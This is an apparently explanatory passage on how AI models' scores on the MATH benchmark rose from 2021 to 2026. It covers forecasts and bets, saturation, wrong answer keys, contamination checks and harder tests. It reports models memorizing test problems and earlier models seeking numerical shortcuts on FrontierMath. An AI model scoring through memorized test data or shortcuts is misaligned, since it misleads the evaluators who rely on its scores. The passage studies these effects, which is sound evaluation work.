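But he doubted that anyone would easily build an effective verifier, a program or model that checks solutions, for MATH. A verifier had raised GPT-3's score by 20 points on the grade-school word problems in GSM8K, but MATH's problems were much more varied. He was also unsure that researchers would seriously try within a year. OpenAI's researchers did, and their process reward model beat a majority vote by almost 9 points, close to the gain he had found easy to imagine. His 2023 record did not include that gain because the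 model's training included test data. Gemini's 2024 result was the first record in his series achieved by selecting answers with a reward model.

Most of the progress between Minerva and Gemini still came from single-sample accuracy, which rose by roughly 47 points in two years. Choosing among 256 samples added 10.5 points to Gemini's score. The specialized Gemini was right on its first attempt about as often as Steinhardt estimated Minerva had been right at least once in 256 attempts.

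### The Barnett–Besiroglu bet

In April 2022, almost three months before Minerva, the researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet money on slower AI progress. Their post, *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, responded to another post arguing that AI could become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. They listed seven milestones and offered even odds that no more than one would happen by the start of 2026. For 2030 they asked for three-to-one odds in their favor. One milestone was a score above 90% on MATH without a calculator. Others included a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a robot that could reliably wash dishes. One person took the 2026 bet, at $500 a side, and another took the 2030 bet.

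After Minerva, Barnett lowered his estimated chance of winning to about 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. He conceded on March 16, 2023, when the MATH record was still 50.3%, because he thought he would probably lose and preferred to settle early. Besiroglu conceded on December 23, 2023, five months before Google's result. Assuming the system used no calculator or test data, that result would have met the 90% threshold, but only with the selection step. The other side would still have needed a second milestone to win.

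Barnett said he changed his mind because MATH was easier than he had thought. He had relied on descriptions of it as a set of hard competition problems. When he downloaded the data, he found many exercises that needed only a standard formula, and he later estimated that these made up about 80% of the dataset. He concluded at the time that he had learned more from Minerva's score about how easy the dataset was than about the mathematical ability of language models.

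Barnett has a point about the problems, a large share of which match exercises in an online practice system, but this doesn't explain why the 2021 models did so badly on them. He mistakenly attributed the low scores to researchers having fine-tuned nothing larger than GPT-2. Hendrycks and colleagues had also trained a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MATH problems, and it scored 5.6%. One of the people who had bet against Barnett suggested instead that the models of the day already had much of the ability, and that better prompting and cleaner data had brought it out. If so, the 2021 scores understated what those models could do, and forecasters who started from 6.9% started too low.

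## Checking what a high MATH score still shows

Other models soon passed Google's 91.1%. In September 2024, OpenAI reported about 95% for o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Barnett's Metaculus question resolved at 94.8%, probably based on that result. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro led Vals AI's table of results on 500 MATH problems with 96.4%. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because the leading models all score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them.

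### How close the leaders are

Grok 4 finished one problem behind Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5 two problems behind. The top sixteen entries were within 13 problems of one another, or 2.6 percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy | Price per million tokens (input / output) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.4% | $2 / $12 |
| GPT OSS 20B | 94.2% | $0.07 / $0.30 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 93.8% | $0.05 / $0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, extended reasoning off | 91.6% | $0.30 / $2.50 |
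| o1 | 90.4% | $15 / $60 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro 002 | 82.8% | $1.25 / $5 |

Of the 60 entries, 23 beat 91.1%, and several of those are small, cheap models. GPT OSS 20B, for example, has about 20 billion parameters, and anyone can download it. Vals AI doesn't describe choosing among multiple samples, so these models apparently beat that score with one attempt per problem, while Google's system needed 256 to reach it.

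Harder tests still separated models that MATH could not. GPT-5 scored 96.0% on Vals AI's problems but 69.3% on the olympiad problems that *MathNet* (Wen, Zainal and colleagues, 2026) collected from the official booklets of 47 countries. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.4% on the same olympiad problems.

The same thing happened at Level 5. Epoch AI chose those 1,324 problems for its own tests because models had not yet saturated them. The best score is now 98%, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024)*. The Gemini 1.5 Pro that Google released in May 2024 scored 41%, between Claude 3 Opus at 37% and GPT-4o at 51%.

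### Why the scores are hard to compare

Oddly, the best score on Epoch AI's test of the hardest problems is higher than the best score on Vals AI's mix of easy and hard ones. Epoch AI may have tested newer models, and it also grades answers differently, using a language model.

The two scores for o1 show how much such differences can matter. OpenAI reported about 95%, and Vals AI got 90.4%, which is more than 20 problems lower on a set of 500. Chance in the choice of problems would rarely produce so large a gap. The prompt may have contributed, since Vals AI asks for an answer given "clearly and concisely," which may not suit a model that benefits from long reasoning. The two organizations may also have used different graders, and they may have tested different versions of o1, since OpenAI announced its figure before it released the full model.

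Whatever the cause, the gap is wider than the difference between first and sixteenth place in the table, so inserting a laboratory's own figure into an outsider's ranking would be a mistake. For the same reason, the 82.8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro 002, a later public release, doesn't show that it was better than the specialized model, which scored 80.6%.

### Wrong reference answers

If some of MATH's reference answers are wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly would score below 100%. *ASyMOB* (2025), which introduces a symbolic algebra test, puts labeling and formatting errors in existing mathematical benchmarks at up to 5–10%. In one olympiad problem it cites, the worked solution reaches y = ½√x, but the reference answer has a stray comma between ½ and √x, so an automatic checker rejects the right answer. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found label errors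 in fifteen benchmarks, including GSM8K. Neither figure measures MATH's own error rate, so the highest score a model could get by answering correctly remains uncertain.

The scores put a rough limit on how many reference answers can be wrong. A model that gets 98% at Level 5 disagrees with the reference answer on about 26 problems. More than 26 reference answers could be wrong only if the model gave some of the same wrong answers or the judge accepted answers that didn't match. A model that solves a problem correctly would not reproduce an error in the reference answer, so if an audit found that 5% of the Level 5 answers were wrong, the 98% would suggest that the model had learned the answer key.

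Errors in the answer key can't explain most of the problems Google's system missed. If 2% of all the test answers were wrong, that would account for at most 100 of the 445 misses.

### Altered problems

MATH has been public since 2021, so any later model may have been trained on its problems and solutions, which researchers call contamination. One way to look for it is to change the problems slightly so that a memorized answer becomes wrong. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this in *MATH-Perturb* for 279 Level 5 problems, 115 from MATH's test set and 164 from its training set.

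Twelve PhD students wrote two new versions of each problem with as few edits as possible. The original method still solves the simple version, which has a different answer, but fails on the hard version. The models had no access to tools, because a short search program would have solved many of the problems.

| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
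| Gemini 1.5 Pro 002 | 77.8% | 77.4% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8% | 51.6% | 27.2% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.1% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

MetaMath-13B, an older model trained on reworded versions of MATH's training problems, is an example of heavy memorization. It solved 32% of the original problems from the training set but only 5% of those from the test set, and its overall score fell by almost two thirds on the simple versions. Gemini 1.5 Pro 002, by contrast, solved just one fewer problem in the simple versions than in the originals, and it did about equally well on problems from the two sets. With so few problems, though, a contamination effect of a few points could go undetected.

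The 21-point drop on the hard versions is more ambiguous, because a model with no memory of MATH would also do worse on harder problems. To separate difficulty from memorization, Huang and colleagues read 20 errors from each of two models. They attributed 40% of the o1-mini errors and 25% of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet errors to memorization, meaning that the model had applied the original problem's method or assumptions where they no longer held.

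In one original problem, three of ten people around a table are chosen at random, and the solver must find the probability that they sit together, which is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a set order and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third, which lowers the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12. A hurried student might make the same mistake without having seen the original, so "memorization" may be too strong for some of these errors. Only 11 of Gemini's 121 wrong answers on the hard versions matched the answer to the original problem.

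MATH-Perturb also suggests that the public Gemini improved considerably during 2024. A later release scored 77.8% on the original problems, far above the 41% that Epoch AI measured for the May release. The two tests used different problems and marking, but Claude 3 Opus scored 42% on one and 37% on the other, so these differences probably explain only a small part of the gap. Google may have used some of the specialized model's training in the later release, though the scores alone can't establish that.

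### Completing problems from their first words

A more direct check is to give a model the beginning of a test problem and see whether it can write the rest. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remaining text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama 3.1-8B, a model of similar size, were 3.8% and 2.4%.

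The researchers then repeated the test on LiveMathBench, a set of problems released after the Qwen model. The model's completion rate was zero, and it answered only 2% of the truncated problems correctly. The earlier result therefore came from having seen MATH-500, not from an ability to guess how problems end.

This check is good evidence that a model was trained on test problems, but it doesn't show how many points this added to the score. A model can reproduce a question from memory and still have to solve it. The instruction-tuned version of this Qwen model lost only 7 points on the simple versions of the altered problems, so the leak probably inflated its score without producing most of it. A completion test can also miss contamination if a model learned from paraphrased problems and never memorized the original wording.

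### Fresh and private problems

Testers can avoid most of these difficulties by using problems that could not have been in the training data. Wu and colleagues generated long arithmetic expressions at random and found that the Qwen models became less accurate as the number of steps grew, with no sign of recall. However, a lower score on new problems may just mean that they are harder.

A fairer design compares a model's scores on two parts of the same test, only one of which the developer has seen. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard problems with short answers, allows this because OpenAI paid for it and has many of the solutions, while Epoch AI holds others back. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that in the three easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems OpenAI had access to and 42% of the held-out ones. In the hardest tier, it solved 25% of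 the accessible problems and 55% of the held-out ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, so there is no clear sign that OpenAI's access helped.

Nobody outside Google can run the altered-problem or completion tests on the specialized Gemini, because both need access to the model. Outsiders can only check its performance on newer problems, such as the 2024 AIME and MathOdyssey, which suggests some skill that didn't depend on having seen the problems before. But those tests are harder than most of MATH, and the scores don't show how much of the model's 80.6% or 91.1% on MATH came from memory.

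The clean result for Gemini 1.5 Pro 002 is only indirect evidence about the math-specialized model, because a public model can differ a lot from an unreleased version. According to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, the public Deep Think scored 61% on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad in Google's own tests, while the unreleased version scored 83%.

### Results on harder problems

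Later models' results on harder tests make it very difficult to argue that their high MATH scores mostly reflect familiarity with MATH. The olympiad, for example, uses new problems every year, and human graders mark full proofs, so remembering or guessing an answer is not enough.

In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), just enough for a gold medal. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that this was a smaller advance than it seemed. The US team's coach rated the five solved problems as easy or medium for the contest, and the sixth as one of the three hardest since 2000. Epoch AI was impressed by the models' reliability, since they had one submission and left no logical gaps. This is good evidence against memorization, even if the problems required no new kind of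 skill.

The next year's results removed the remaining doubt about the sixth problem's difficulty range. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a model from RedNote, the Chinese company also called Xiaohongshu, achieved the first perfect AI score. Huawei also announced a perfect score. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), the companies received the problems only after the human contestants had finished. Seven of the 666 contestants had perfect scores.

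FrontierMath's Tier 4 requires even more advanced knowledge. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its original 50 problems, each of which took several weeks. The best score was about 5% when it opened in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%, according to an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI (henry, 2026, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*). By then an audit had corrected 12 problems and removed 7, so even experts writing a small test had made many errors.

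OpenAI's access to part of Tier 4 can't explain that score. Epoch AI was holding back 20 problems before the audit. Even if all seven removed problems were among them, 13 would remain, and a model that misses only about one problem in the whole tier must have solved nearly all of those. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last unsolved problem, also said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, but Astra's solution was close to his own.

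Experts have since graded full solutions to research-level problems. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) gave five systems ten research problems with known solutions, and thirty reviewers judged the anonymized answers. GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own, and a system built around it solved nine. Models still struggle with unsolved problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested models on 68 open problems that require a computer-checked proof, and Astra solved two.

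These results are strong evidence that later models can do mathematics far beyond MATH, but they can't confirm the score of a model that Google trained two years earlier and never entered in any of these tests. A high MATH score in 2024 also didn't imply such abilities. When FrontierMath appeared that November, two months after o1 scored 95% on MATH, leading models solved less than 2% of its problems.
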